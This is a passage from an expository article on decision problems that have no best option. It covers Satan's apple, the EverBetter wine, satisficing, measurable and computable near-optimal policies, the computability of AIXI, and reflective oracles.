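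The proof uses a network of one-way roads on which only the last road, into the destination, has a cost. Because of discounting, the agent should arrive as late as possible. But if it always takes the same road out of a junction, it can't visit a junction twice without going in circles forever. A route that passes through every junction exactly once therefore arrives as late as possible, and deciding whether such a route exists is a well-known NP-complete problem.

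A deadline keeps more policies than this and still guarantees a best one, but the agent then waits until the last permitted step, whether the deadline is 44 steps or 1,000. Similarly, if it must go with a probability of at least 0.01 at every step, it goes with a probability of exactly 0.01. A designer may have chosen these numbers only to ensure that a best policy exists, but they determine when the agent acts. If the delay itself matters, the designer can penalize each step of waiting by more than 0.1, which makes going at once the best policy even without a deadline.

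## What is it rational to do when every option is beaten by another?

A designer can add a deadline or a penalty to an objective that has no best policy. Someone whose own preferences leave no best option still has to act, and philosophers disagree about what it is rational for that person to do.

### Wine, charity and an endless stay in Hell

John Pollock published a well-known example in 1983. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). When should its owner drink it? *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992) discusses a version in which the owner is immortal, so death doesn't set a deadline.

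Suppose the wine is worth n/(n + 10) if the owner opens it after n years, and 0 if the owner never does. It is worth 0.5 after 10 years, 0.9 after 90 and 0.99 after 990, but its value never reaches 1. Pollock's description also fits a wine that gains one unit of value every year without limit.

Arntzenius and colleagues refer to a more realistic variant by Cliff Landesman, about when to wind up a charitable trust. Suppose a trust of $1 million grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, and a dollar always does the same amount of good. After 50 years the trust can spend $11.5 million, and after 100 years $131.5 million, but trustees who always wait do no good. If there is also a constant risk of losing the fund, and it is above about 4.8 percent a year, the trustees should spend the money at once. If the risk is lower, waiting another year still raises the expected amount.

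In "Trumped", a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, after which he will return to Purgatory forever. Since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, he accepts. As he leaves Hell, God offers two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts again. If he stopped after ten deals, he would have 20 days in Heaven for 10 in Hell, but he accepts every deal and so spends eternity in Hell.

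The wine example can involve either a single choice among infinitely many options or an infinite series of choices. If the owner gives the bottle to a merchant and fixes a delivery date, the owner chooses just once, and every date is worse than some later one. If the owner decides each year whether to open the bottle, the owner may wait forever, like the agent with the button that gives a larger reward for waiting.

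Arntzenius and colleagues say that Trump's mistake is to ignore which offers he will accept later. Suppose declining an offer ends the series, and he expects to accept every later offer. Then accepting now means staying in Hell forever, so he should decline. But the story leaves open whether declining ends the series, and if it doesn't, the answer may be different. They therefore devised a harder case in which the agent does think about later choices.

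### Satan's apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version (*Binding and Its Consequences*, 2010), the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking the first n pieces is therefore worth 1 − 2^(−n), and taking them all is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

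Satan argues as follows:

1. Suppose Eve takes only finitely many of the other pieces. Taking piece 1 as well gives her another 0.5, and she stays in the Garden.
2. Suppose she takes infinitely many of the other pieces. She has to leave whatever she does with piece 1, and taking it still gives her another 0.5.
3. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is therefore 0.5 better off with piece 1.
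4. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she should take them all.

The first three steps are correct. For the case where Eve chooses all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues locate the error in the last step, which would be valid with finitely many options. Suppose you are choosing a party outfit from a finite wardrobe, and your green pants improve every combination of other clothes. At least one outfit is best, and it must include the green pants, because otherwise you could improve it by putting them on. This argument depends on a best option existing, and Eve has no best set of pieces. Each piece improves any set that lacks it, but taking every piece is nine units worse than taking none.

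If Satan offers the pieces one at a time, the answer depends on whether Eve can bind herself, that is, commit irrevocably to a future course of action. If she can, she may commit to taking only the first million pieces. She then gets almost the whole apple and stays in the Garden, although committing to one more piece would have been slightly better.

If she can't bind herself, she has to consider how her present choice will affect her later ones. If taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. But this influence has to be extremely reliable. If she had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

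Suppose instead that Eve is sure her present choice has no influence on later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she must then take every piece, even though this gets her expelled. Resolving to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because she would gain by breaking the resolution at the next piece. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece for Eve. Adviser 37 wants the best for Eve and can't affect the other advisers, so should recommend taking piece 37. Every other adviser should recommend taking a piece for the same reason, and together their recommendations get her expelled.

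Arntzenius and colleagues would ban infinite cases from decision theory only as a last resort, as with unbounded utility. They also reject norms that condemn a whole sequence of choices when each choice in it is rational. They argue that such a norm couldn't motivate anyone, because people face one decision at a time.

They apply this view to Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he always says "0". They would call Fred irrational only if he could have made himself more likely to win by forming an intention at the start, and didn't. In their view, agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

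### Is the inability to commit an excuse?

Meacham turns this position into a general Binding Principle. If a theory of rational choice has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. He objects that the principle has consequences for other debates, including the one about Newcomb's problem.

In that problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in one box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take a second box too. The second box always contains $1,000. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes. They take both boxes, because their choice can't change the contents, and they usually leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what they would expect if they learned that they had performed it. They take only the first box and usually leave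 with $1 million. They use this difference in winnings as an argument against causal decision theory, known as "Why ain'cha rich?"

One reply is that evidential decision theorists lose money in other cases. Suppose the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction and bets on the Yankees, with an expected profit of $7 over the ten games. An evidential decision theorist who hears "you will win" would rather win $2 than $1, and after hearing "you will lose" would rather lose $1 than $2, so they always bet on the Red Sox, with an expected loss of $7.

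This reply fails under the Binding Principle. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing the predictions, so her losses wouldn't count against her theory. But binding doesn't help a causal decision theorist if the predictor filled the boxes before he was born. The principle removes a defense of causal decision theory and leaves the original challenge in place, which is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues because they are causal decision theorists.

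Meacham's main objection is that giving Eve the power to bind herself changes her problem by adding options. A theory under which she does badly in the original problem can't be defended on the grounds that she would have done well in a different one. That defense would work if every theory led to disaster for an agent who can't bind herself, but what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory doesn't. Under it, an agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start, judging by her initial beliefs and preferences. Eve may then stop after 100 pieces without having made any commitment.

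Cohesive decision theory has problems of its own. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the company at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best plan is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there.

Cohesive decision theory also doesn't settle how many pieces Eve should take. The theory requires her to follow the plan with the highest expected utility, but every plan that keeps her in the Garden is worse than the same plan with one more piece. Like binding, it replaces her series of choices with a single choice that has no best option.

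### Discontinuity at infinity

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) attribute such cases to "discontinuity at infinity", in which a sequence of choices converges to a choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of the utilities in the sequence. With Meacham's apple, utility approaches 1 as Eve takes more pieces, but taking every piece has utility −9. Utility is therefore not upper semicontinuous, as with the button.

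Comparing whole plans doesn't necessarily prevent the disaster. *God Meets Satan's Apple* (Rubio 2017) describes a rule, considered by Bartha and colleagues, that forbids an act if another available act belongs to a better plan than any plan containing the first. If Eve takes only piece 1, she gets 0.5. If she refuses it, she gets less, because any finite number of the remaining pieces add up to less than 0.5. The rule therefore forbids her to refuse piece 1. It also forbids her to refuse piece 2, since taking the first two pieces gives 0.75 and any plan that skips the second gives less. The same reasoning applies to each later piece, so she ends up taking them all.

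If Satan isn't in a hurry, Eve can eat one piece after another forever without ever having eaten infinitely many. Rubio repeats an example from Bartha and colleagues in which going slowly doesn't help. Saint Peter lets you choose how many days to spend in heaven by making one mark for each day in an infinitely long notebook, but you have to make the marks in hell, so you never get to heaven if you keep making them forever.

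Bartha and colleagues connect these cases to money pumps. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can charge this person a small fee for each swap until they own the item they started with and have less money. Philosophers often cite this as proof that circular preferences are irrational. But Eve can end up worse off in a similar way, and there is no obvious defect in preferring the Garden to exile and more apple to less. Bartha and colleagues examine several ways out, including binding, and conclude that if these fail, money pump arguments are invalid.

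A defender of money pumps could restrict the argument to finite series of trades. Someone with circular preferences has lost money after three swaps, while Eve is better off after any finite number of pieces and loses only by taking infinitely many. The argument against circular preferences would survive, but the defender would have to give up the claim that all preferences that expose someone to a sure loss are irrational.

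### Which dates are rational for the wine?

If the owner has to fix a date at the start, each date is still worse than the next, so the problem doesn't depend on making a series of choices. The main answers for the wine worth n/(n + 10) differ as follows.

| Answer | Open after 1 year (worth 0.09) | Open after 1,000 years (worth 0.99) | Never open (worth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is permitted | Irrational | Irrational | Irrational |
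| Anything is permitted | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| Anything within 0.01 of the supremum is permitted | Irrational | Rational | Irrational |
| Picking any date is permitted | Rational | Rational | Irrational |

The first answer follows from the rule that one must never choose an option if a better one is available. The wine then creates a rational dilemma, in which every choice is irrational. The trouble is that the owner who waits 1,000 years is then as irrational as the one who never opens the bottle. In some cases, Arntzenius and colleagues avoid this by only ranking the options. If God lets you choose how long to live, and your utility grows in proportion to the years, they say that asking for two years is better than asking for one, and so on, but they don't call any answer rational without qualification. The ranking is correct, but it doesn't determine how many years to ask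 for.

Rubio argues for the second answer in a special case, where God chooses a world to create and every world is worse than some other. Suppose it would be wrong or irrational to create a particular world. Creating any worse world is then forbidden too. A perfect God never does what is forbidden, so on the classical view those worlds are impossible and aren't among God's options. But choosing the worst of the remaining worlds is also forbidden, because it is now the worst option. Repeating the argument rules out every world. Rubio concludes that a classical theist should accept that God may create any world, however bad.

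The argument doesn't apply to the wine, because its owner can act irrationally, so a forbidden date is still an option. But two of Rubio's assumptions lead to a dilemma here. One is that choosing the worst available option is forbidden, unless it is the only one. The other is that removing options can't make a permitted option forbidden. If the owner had to choose between year 1,000 and year 1,001, year 1,000 would be worse and therefore forbidden. By the second assumption, it must also be forbidden when every date is available. The same reasoning applies to every other date.

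Anyone who wants to permit year 1,000 therefore has to say that it is acceptable when infinitely many dates are better but not when only one is. The reason for this odd-sounding distinction is that the owner can choose the best date when there are only two but not when there are infinitely many.

### Settling for good enough

The third answer is a form of satisficing, which means choosing something that is good enough. Herbert Simon used the idea to explain how people with limited reasoning ability make decisions. Michael Slote makes a stronger claim in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), that satisficing can be rational even when someone could get a better option without giving anything up. In one of his examples, someone selling a house accepts a good offer at once, although waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost or risk.

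Schmidtz treats satisficing and optimizing as different rules for ending a search. In a cafeteria line, a satisficer takes the first meal that is good enough. An optimizer keeps looking until there are no more meals or looking further isn't worth the trouble, then takes the best one found. Schmidtz thinks satisficing in one part of life makes sense because it leaves time for other goals. It doesn't justify choosing the worse of two known options. If a seller has offers of $200,000 and $210,000, the fact that both are satisfactory is no reason to take the lower one.

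This objection counts more against Slote's seller than against the owner of the wine, because the seller can meet it by taking the higher offer. The owner already knows every date and can compare them without effort, so he can't justify settling as a way to save time. But the objection applies to every date he could choose, so if any choice is rational, it must be one he could have improved on.

Setting the threshold is difficult. Jitendranath says in *Optimization and Beyond* that any choice would be arbitrary. For cases with no best act, Meacham adopts a rule that permits any act whose utility is within 1/10ᵏ of a unit of the least upper bound, for some large k. If utility has no upper bound, the rule permits any act worth at least 10ᵏ units.

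If k is 3, the owner of the bounded wine has to wait at least 9,990 years. If we measure the same preferences in units a tenth as large, every value becomes ten times as high and the minimum rises to 99,990 years. For the wine that gains one original unit a year without limit, the same change lowers the minimum from 1,000 years to 100. Changing the unit doesn't change what the owner prefers, but it makes the rule stricter for the bounded wine and more lenient for the other.

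The owner of the bounded wine can remove the dependence on units by requiring a fixed share of the difference between never drinking the wine and the supremum. Whatever the units, a share of 99 percent requires waiting 990 years and 99.9 percent requires 9,990, but nothing in the owner's preferences favors one share over the other. The unbounded wine has no finite difference to take a share of. Even an agreed threshold would permit infinitely many dates.

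### Choosing a way to decide

Schmidtz's own answer for the wine needs no threshold. He suggests that a rational owner might resolve to drink it by the end of the year and then pick New Year's Eve as the obvious date. The owner can't defend New Year's Eve against the following day, but can defend picking some date, because the only alternative is to remain undecided forever, and every date is better than never. The drawback is that the owner may pick a very early date, and within a year the wine has reached less than a tenth of its possible value.

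Pollock came to think that outside simple problems there is normally no best option. His *Against Optimality* gives the example of an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is slightly better than delivering it to office 2. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than either, and delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better still. Since the robot can almost always add another useful step, there is usually no best plan.

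Pollock proposes that an agent merge the plans it has adopted into a master plan and keep looking for changes that raise the plan's expected value. In the abstract of a related paper, *Plans And Decisions* (2005), he describes decision-making as a "non-terminating process without a precise target".

This works well for the robot, because it can add the battery charge without delaying the delivery. It can fail in his own wine example. An owner who plans to open the bottle in year 10 can improve the plan by moving the date to year 20, then to year 30. If the owner keeps postponing before each planned date, the bottle is never opened. The owner has to stop improving the plan at some point, even though each further improvement would still raise its value.

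## Can near-best actions be combined into a measurable and computable policy?

Choosing a nearly best option is simple when there is only one choice to make, such as the date for opening the wine. A policy must specify an action for every state, and there may be infinitely many states. If the optimal value is finite, each state has an action whose value is as close to optimal as desired. But a policy built from these actions can be too irregular to have an expected value, or impossible for any program to carry out.

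### How small losses add up

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent always takes an action whose value in the Bellman equation is within 0.01 of the best in its current state. The agent loses at most 0.01 at the first step, 0.9 × 0.01 at the second, 0.81 × 0.01 at the third and so on, for a total of at most 0.1. Light proves that, in general, a policy is ε-optimal if the value of its action is within ε(1 − γ) of the best in every state.

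No wider margin would work in every problem. Suppose one state has two actions that earn 1 and 0.99. An agent that always takes the second action loses 0.01 at every step, so at γ = 0.9 its policy is worth 9.9 instead of 10. The margin also narrows as the agent becomes more patient. At γ = 0.99, an agent must choose an action within 0.001 of the best in every state to guarantee that it loses at most 0.1 overall.

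Without discounting, the formula gives a margin of zero, and even that isn't enough for the button that pays more for waiting.

Light's theorem also assumes that some measurable rule picks a nearly best action in every state. Such a rule always exists if rewards are bounded and there are finitely or countably many states, but it may not exist if the state is a price or stock level that can take any value in an interval.

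### Why the rule has to be measurable

Suppose the state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent can go left and earn 1 or go right and earn 0.99, so both actions are within 0.01 of the best. A policy is described by the set L of numbers at which the agent goes left, and its expected reward is 0.99 plus 0.01 times the length of L. If L is the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected reward is 0.993.

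Some sets of numbers have no length. Using the axiom of choice, mathematicians can construct a set L such that every measurable set containing L has length 1, but every measurable set inside L has length 0. If the agent goes left exactly when the state is in L, it makes a nearly best choice every time, but its expected reward and its probability of going left are undefined.

*Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2012) shows how this affects planning. An agent chooses an action, which leads to a random state, and then chooses a second action, which determines the cost. To evaluate the first action, the agent has to average the cost of the second over the states that might follow. If only countably many states can follow, this average is a sum and exists for every policy as long as the costs are bounded above or below. If uncountably many can follow, the average is an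 integral, which requires the second choice to depend on the state in a sufficiently regular way.

One could also define an average for irregular policies by approximating their rewards with measurable functions. For the scattered set L, approximating the reward from above gives an average of 1, and from below gives 0.99. Bertsekas and Shreve, in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, warn that two natural definitions like these can assign different values to the same policy. The more common approach is to allow only measurable policies. The difficulty is then choosing a class of policies narrow enough for every expected value to exist but wide enough to include nearly best ones.

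### Blackwell's example

The most familiar class consists of Borel measurable policies. The Borel sets of numbers are the intervals and all the sets built from them by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Borel sets in the plane are built from rectangles in the same way. A policy is Borel measurable if, for every Borel set of actions, the states in which it picks an action from that set also form a Borel set.

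In 1965 David Blackwell showed that this class can be too narrow. In his example, which Light describes, states and actions are numbers from 0 to 1. Let B be a Borel set in the unit square. Taking action a in state s earns 1 if the point (s, a) is in B, and 0 otherwise. Let E be the set of states in which some action earns 1, which is the projection of B onto the state axis. The optimal reward is 1 in E and 0 elsewhere, and every state has a best action.

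The projection of a Borel set need not be Borel. If B is chosen so that its projection E is not Borel, the optimal value is not a Borel measurable function of the state, even though the reward function is Borel measurable.

So no Borel policy comes within 0.5 of the best in every state. Since rewards are either 0 or 1, such a policy would have to earn 1 in every state in E. It can't earn 1 anywhere else, so the states in which it earns 1 would be exactly E. But for any Borel policy those states form a Borel set, and E isn't one. Every Borel policy therefore earns 0 in some state where it could have earned 1. Randomizing doesn't help, because the states in which a randomized Borel policy has a positive chance of earning 1 also form a Borel set.

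For any single state in E, however, it is easy to find an optimal Borel policy, which takes an action that earns 1 in that state and repeats it in every other state. Bertsekas and Shreve point out that, from any fixed starting state, the optimal value is the same whether the agent is limited to Borel policies or can use a much larger class. The larger class matters only when a single policy must be nearly optimal from every starting state.

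Blackwell weakened the requirement. Given a probability distribution p over starting states, a policy is (p, ε)-optimal if it comes within ε of the optimal value except on a set of starting states that has probability zero under p. A Borel policy of this kind exists for every p and every positive ε. If the starting state is drawn from p, it is almost surely not one of the exceptions.

Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, find a (p, ε)-optimal policy much less appealing than one that is nearly best in every state. People often don't know p, or it changes while the system is in use, and then they need a new policy. Suppose p is uniform on the states from 0 to 1. Any single state then has probability zero, so a policy can be (p, ε)-optimal even if it earns 0 instead of 1 in state 0.3. If the system later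 starts in state 0.3 every morning, the policy loses the whole reward every day. In a problem with several steps, the planner also has to find a suitable distribution for each step before choosing the actions.

Borel policies can be sufficient under stronger assumptions. Some Borel policy picks a best action in every state if the states form a Borel space, each state's available actions form a compact set, rewards are upper semicontinuous, and transitions are continuous. A Borel space is one with the same structure as a Borel set in a complete metric space that has a countable dense subset, such as the real line.

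Burgess and Maitra (1992), in *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections*, show that compactness and upper semicontinuity don't guarantee a measurable optimal policy when the set of states is more general than a Borel space. They construct a one-day problem with both properties. Every state has a best action by the extreme value theorem, but no Borel measurable rule picks a best action in every state. Their construction uses a function that is not Borel measurable although its graph is a Borel set, which is impossible if the states form a Borel space.

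### Selecting one action per state

A selection theorem gives conditions under which a measurable rule can pick one acceptable action in every state. Kazimierz Kuratowski and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved the most widely used one, which Kuratowski (1966) summarizes. Their theorem guarantees such a rule under three conditions. First, the actions must belong to a complete space with a countable dense subset. Second, the set of acceptable actions in each state must be nonempty and closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points. Third, for every open set of actions, the states with an acceptable action in that set must form a measurable set.

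The proof uses a list of actions and, in each state, picks the first acceptable one. Suppose states and actions range from 0 to 1, the reward for action a in state s is 1 − |a − s|, and any action within 0.1 of s is acceptable. If the list is the fractions 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, the agent takes action 0 in states up to 0.1, action 1 in states from 0.9, action 1/2 in states from 0.4 to 0.6, and so on. It uses each action on one interval or a few, so the policy is Borel measurable.

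In general, F(s) may be so thin that it contains no action on the list. The proof then takes the first listed action within a distance of 1/2 from F(s), then the first one within 1/4 that is also close to the previous choice, then one within 1/8, and so on. These choices converge, and their limit is in F(s) because F(s) is closed. Each choice is a measurable function of the state, so the limit is too.

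The order of the list is arbitrary, but it determines the policy. If the list starts with 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 instead, the agent in the example never uses any other action. In state 0.05 it takes action 0.1, while with the original list it takes action 0, and both actions earn 0.95. The list is therefore a tie-breaking rule, although the proof uses it only to make the policy measurable.

The method fails in Blackwell's example. For each action on a countable list, the states in which it earns 1 form a Borel set, and so does the union of these sets. Since E isn't a Borel set, there is some state in E for which no action on the list earns 1. When the reward is 1 − |a − s|, a listed action close to a good one is nearly as good, but in Blackwell's example it may earn nothing.

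The Jankov-von Neumann theorem covers this case by allowing a wider class of rules. For any Borel set B in the square, there is a rule that picks, for every state s in the projection E, an action a such that (s, a) is in B. The rule is measurable with respect to the sigma-algebra generated by the analytic sets, which are the projections of Borel sets. The usual proof represents each point of B by infinite sequences of whole numbers and chooses, for each state, the sequence that comes first in dictionary order. A different representation can give a different rule, so here too the policy depends on an arbitrary ordering.

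In *The Optimal Reward Operator in Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin use policies that are measurable in this sense. They prove that for any finite number of moves and any positive ε, one of these policies is ε-optimal. But in a problem with several steps, the second action depends on a state that depends on the first action, so the planner has to compose two functions of this kind, and the composition may fall outside the class.

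Shreve and Bertsekas therefore use universally measurable policies. A set is universally measurable if, for every probability distribution, it differs from some Borel set only by a set of probability zero. The Borel set may depend on the distribution, but the original set always has a definite probability. Every analytic set, including the projection E in Blackwell's example, is universally measurable. Combining two universally measurable functions gives another.

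With universally measurable policies, the basic results are the same as for countably many states. For every positive ε, some policy is ε-optimal from every starting state, and if every state has a best action at each step, some policy is exactly optimal. Shreve and Bertsekas prove these results for a finite number of steps, and *Universally Measurable Policies in Dynamic Programming* proves that ε-optimal policies exist in a general setting, without requiring countably many states. In Blackwell's example, one universally measurable policy earns 1 in every state in E.

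A controller that reads its state from a digital sensor has only finitely many readings, so Blackwell's problem never arises directly. But a program must also be able to carry out the policy, which can be impossible even with countably many states.

### Ties that no program can detect

Suppose each state is a computer program q that outputs 0 or 1 if it ever halts. In state q, an agent chooses between two actions. Action A earns 1/2. Action B earns 1/2 + 2^(−n) if q halts after n steps with output 1, and 1/2 − 2^(−n) if q halts after n steps with output 0. If q never halts, B also earns 1/2, so the actions tie.

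A program can calculate both rewards to any precision, because running q for k steps determines the reward for B to within 2^(−k). But no program picks a best action in every state, however it breaks ties. Suppose a program P did. One could then write a program q that runs P on q's own code. If P picks B, q outputs 0, which makes B worse than A. If P picks A, q outputs 1, which makes B better than A. P picks the worse action in both cases.

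It is easy to pick a nearly best action by running q for six steps. If q halts by then, the exact reward for B is known. If it doesn't, the rewards for the two actions differ by at most 2^(−7), or about 0.008, so either action is within 0.01 of the best. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing actions this way gives a policy within 0.1 of the optimal value.

A program that calculates two values more and more precisely will eventually detect any difference between them, but if they are equal, it can never rule out a difference too small to have appeared yet. This causes difficulty here because B may be better or worse than A. If B could only be better or equal, a program could always pick B without checking for a tie.

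### Exact and approximate versions of AIXI

The same difficulty affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent with a prior that favors environments with shorter descriptions. If w(ν) is the positive prior weight of environment ν, AIXI predicts what will happen with the mixture

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν,

and updates the weights after each observation. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward according to ξ, assuming that it will also choose optimally at all later steps.

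AIXI isn't computable, but some uncomputable things are further from being computable than others. Computability theorists measure this distance with the arithmetical hierarchy, whose lowest levels are as follows.

- **Δ₁, or computable:** a program finds the answer and halts.
- **Δ₂, or limit computable:** a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the correct one, but nobody can tell in general when it has settled. For example, a program can guess that q never halts and change its answer if q does halt.
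- **Δ₃:** the same, except that the program may also consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program halts.

At Δ₄, the program may consult an even stronger oracle. For quantities such as the value of an action, settling means the estimates converge.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that if the optimal values are at one level of the arithmetical hierarchy, some ε-optimal policy is at the same level, while their construction of an exactly optimal policy needs the next level up. The ε-optimal policy estimates every action's value to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. The exactly optimal policy takes the first of the best actions in an arbitrary order, so that action must be strictly better than every action before it and at least as good as every action after it. If the values are computable, a program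 can confirm in finite time that one action is strictly better than another, but it can't confirm that an action is at least as good as another when their values are equal.

The results for an infinite lifetime with discounting are as follows. Each entry is a level that is sufficient.

| Agent | Within ε of the optimum | Exactly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
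| AIXI, counting all rewards | Δ₂ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, counting only rewards in histories that never end | Δ₃ | Δ₄ |

AIXI appears twice because some environments in its class can end, after which the agent observes nothing more. The original definition for an infinite lifetime counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the environment, while another earns 0.01 and leads to an endless future without rewards. The original definition makes the agent take the second action. Leike and Hutter propose counting all rewards, which makes it take the first. This change also lowers the level by one, which makes an ε-optimal version of AIXI limit computable.

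Ties are only one reason AIXI is uncomputable. Suppose a program could carry out AIXI's policy. Then some computable environment could run the same program, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions matched the program's, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the first mismatch. As AIXI learned to predict its rewards, the expected value of its policy would shrink toward 0. But AIXI would always give this environment at least its prior weight, so the expected value of deviating would never fall below that weight. Deviating would eventually have the higher expected value, so the policy wouldn't be optimal. Leike and Hutter show that, for some versions of the prior and a finite lifetime, even a policy within 1/9 of the optimum is uncomputable.

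Leike and Hutter consider limit computability a minimum requirement for an ideal meant to guide practical research, because ordinary programs cannot approach anything at a higher level. It is still a weak guarantee, because an agent has to act at a particular time, when it may not yet have settled on the right action and cannot tell whether it has.

They also show that the margin ε can shrink over time without raising the level, so an agent's expected future reward can converge to the optimum. They conclude that settling for ε-optimality isn't very restrictive. This is true of the value an agent achieves, but agents within the same margin can still behave very differently.

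### Why reflective oracles randomize at ties

An agent can also be exactly optimal without detecting ties if it may choose at random and has a reflective oracle, like the one in the procrastination paradox. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) developed such an oracle for agents that reason about each other. Their main example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. If each player is a program that predicts the other by running its code, neither program finishes.

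A reflective oracle takes a program M and a number p. It returns 1 if the probability that M outputs 1 is above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may return either at random.

The oracle must sometimes answer randomly because a program can query it about the program's own output. Suppose a program M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is above 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 0, which contradicts x being above 1/2. If x is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, which is also a contradiction. So x must be 1/2, and this is consistent because M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case in which the oracle may randomize.

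An agent with two actions can make a decision by asking a single question. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a program output 1 with probability

(1 + u₁ − u₀) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and uses the answer as its action. If u₁ is 0.8 and u₀ is 0.5, the probability is 0.65, so the agent takes action 1. If the utilities differ at all, the probability is on the correct side of 1/2 and the oracle's answer is correct. If they are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the answer may be random, but either action is optimal, so the agent doesn't need to detect the tie.

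*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that this question still matters when the agent can calculate each action's value to any precision, because picking the action with the highest estimate would not deal with exact ties. With more than two actions, the agent can compare each one in turn with the best so far.

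The oracle also handles the program q that does the opposite of what the agent does. Suppose q can query the same oracle about the agent's choice and takes equally long to output 0 or 1. If the agent picks B with probability above 1/2, q usually outputs 0 and B is worse on average. If the probability is below 1/2, B is better on average. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent only if the agent picks B with probability 1/2. The expected rewards of A and B are then equal, so the agent is optimal.

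Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that every environment in a large class defined with the oracle has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can carry out. The policy may randomize when actions tie. Optimal policies that never randomize also exist, but typically no program with the oracle can carry them out. As in most of decision theory, randomizing in a fixed environment doesn't increase the agent's reward, but here it lets the agent carry out an optimal policy that it otherwise couldn't.

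Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Such an oracle answers questions about what programs will output, but it can't be used to decide whether they halt. For a program that never halts, the oracle may give either answer or a random one, and that answer looks the same as one about a program that halts. With a limit-computable oracle, the exactly optimal policies are limit computable too, whereas Leike and Hutter prove limit computability for AIXI only by allowing a margin of ε. The two results concern different classes of environments, so the oracle doesn't make the original AIXI any easier to compute.

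### Ties between several agents

In a game, how an agent breaks a tie can affect whether the other players' actions are optimal. In matching pennies, each player is indifferent between heads and tails only if the other chooses heads with probability 1/2. If one player used any other probability, the opponent would have a unique best action, and that player's choice would not be a best response to it. A reflective oracle therefore has to make both players choose heads with probability 1/2, although either would do equally well with any other probability if the opponent's stayed the same.

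This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that decide by consulting a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that some reflective oracle leads to each equilibrium of such a game.

Wyeth and colleagues extend this to players who don't know each other's policies. A player who starts with a prior over possible opponents is guaranteed to learn to predict the actual ones only if the prior gives them some weight. Such a prior is hard to construct because the best reply to a class of policies often lies outside the class. But when programs have access to a reflective oracle, the class of policies they can carry out includes the best replies to that class. In a known game that repeats forever, players with suitable priors over this class eventually play almost as they would in an approximate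 equilibrium. If the game is also unknown, players who explore by acting on randomly sampled hypotheses still converge to approximate equilibrium, and their policies are limit computable.

Recent work applies the same idea to prediction. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why an ordinary, deterministic oracle doesn't help. An ideal predictor for everything that programs with the oracle can generate is too complex for those programs to compute. A stronger oracle makes that predictor computable, but it also enlarges the class of things to predict, and programs with the stronger oracle can't compute the ideal predictor for the larger class. With a reflective oracle, the ideal predictor belongs to the class it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles, and a new variant called reflective universal inductors, for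 agents that also have to predict their own actions.

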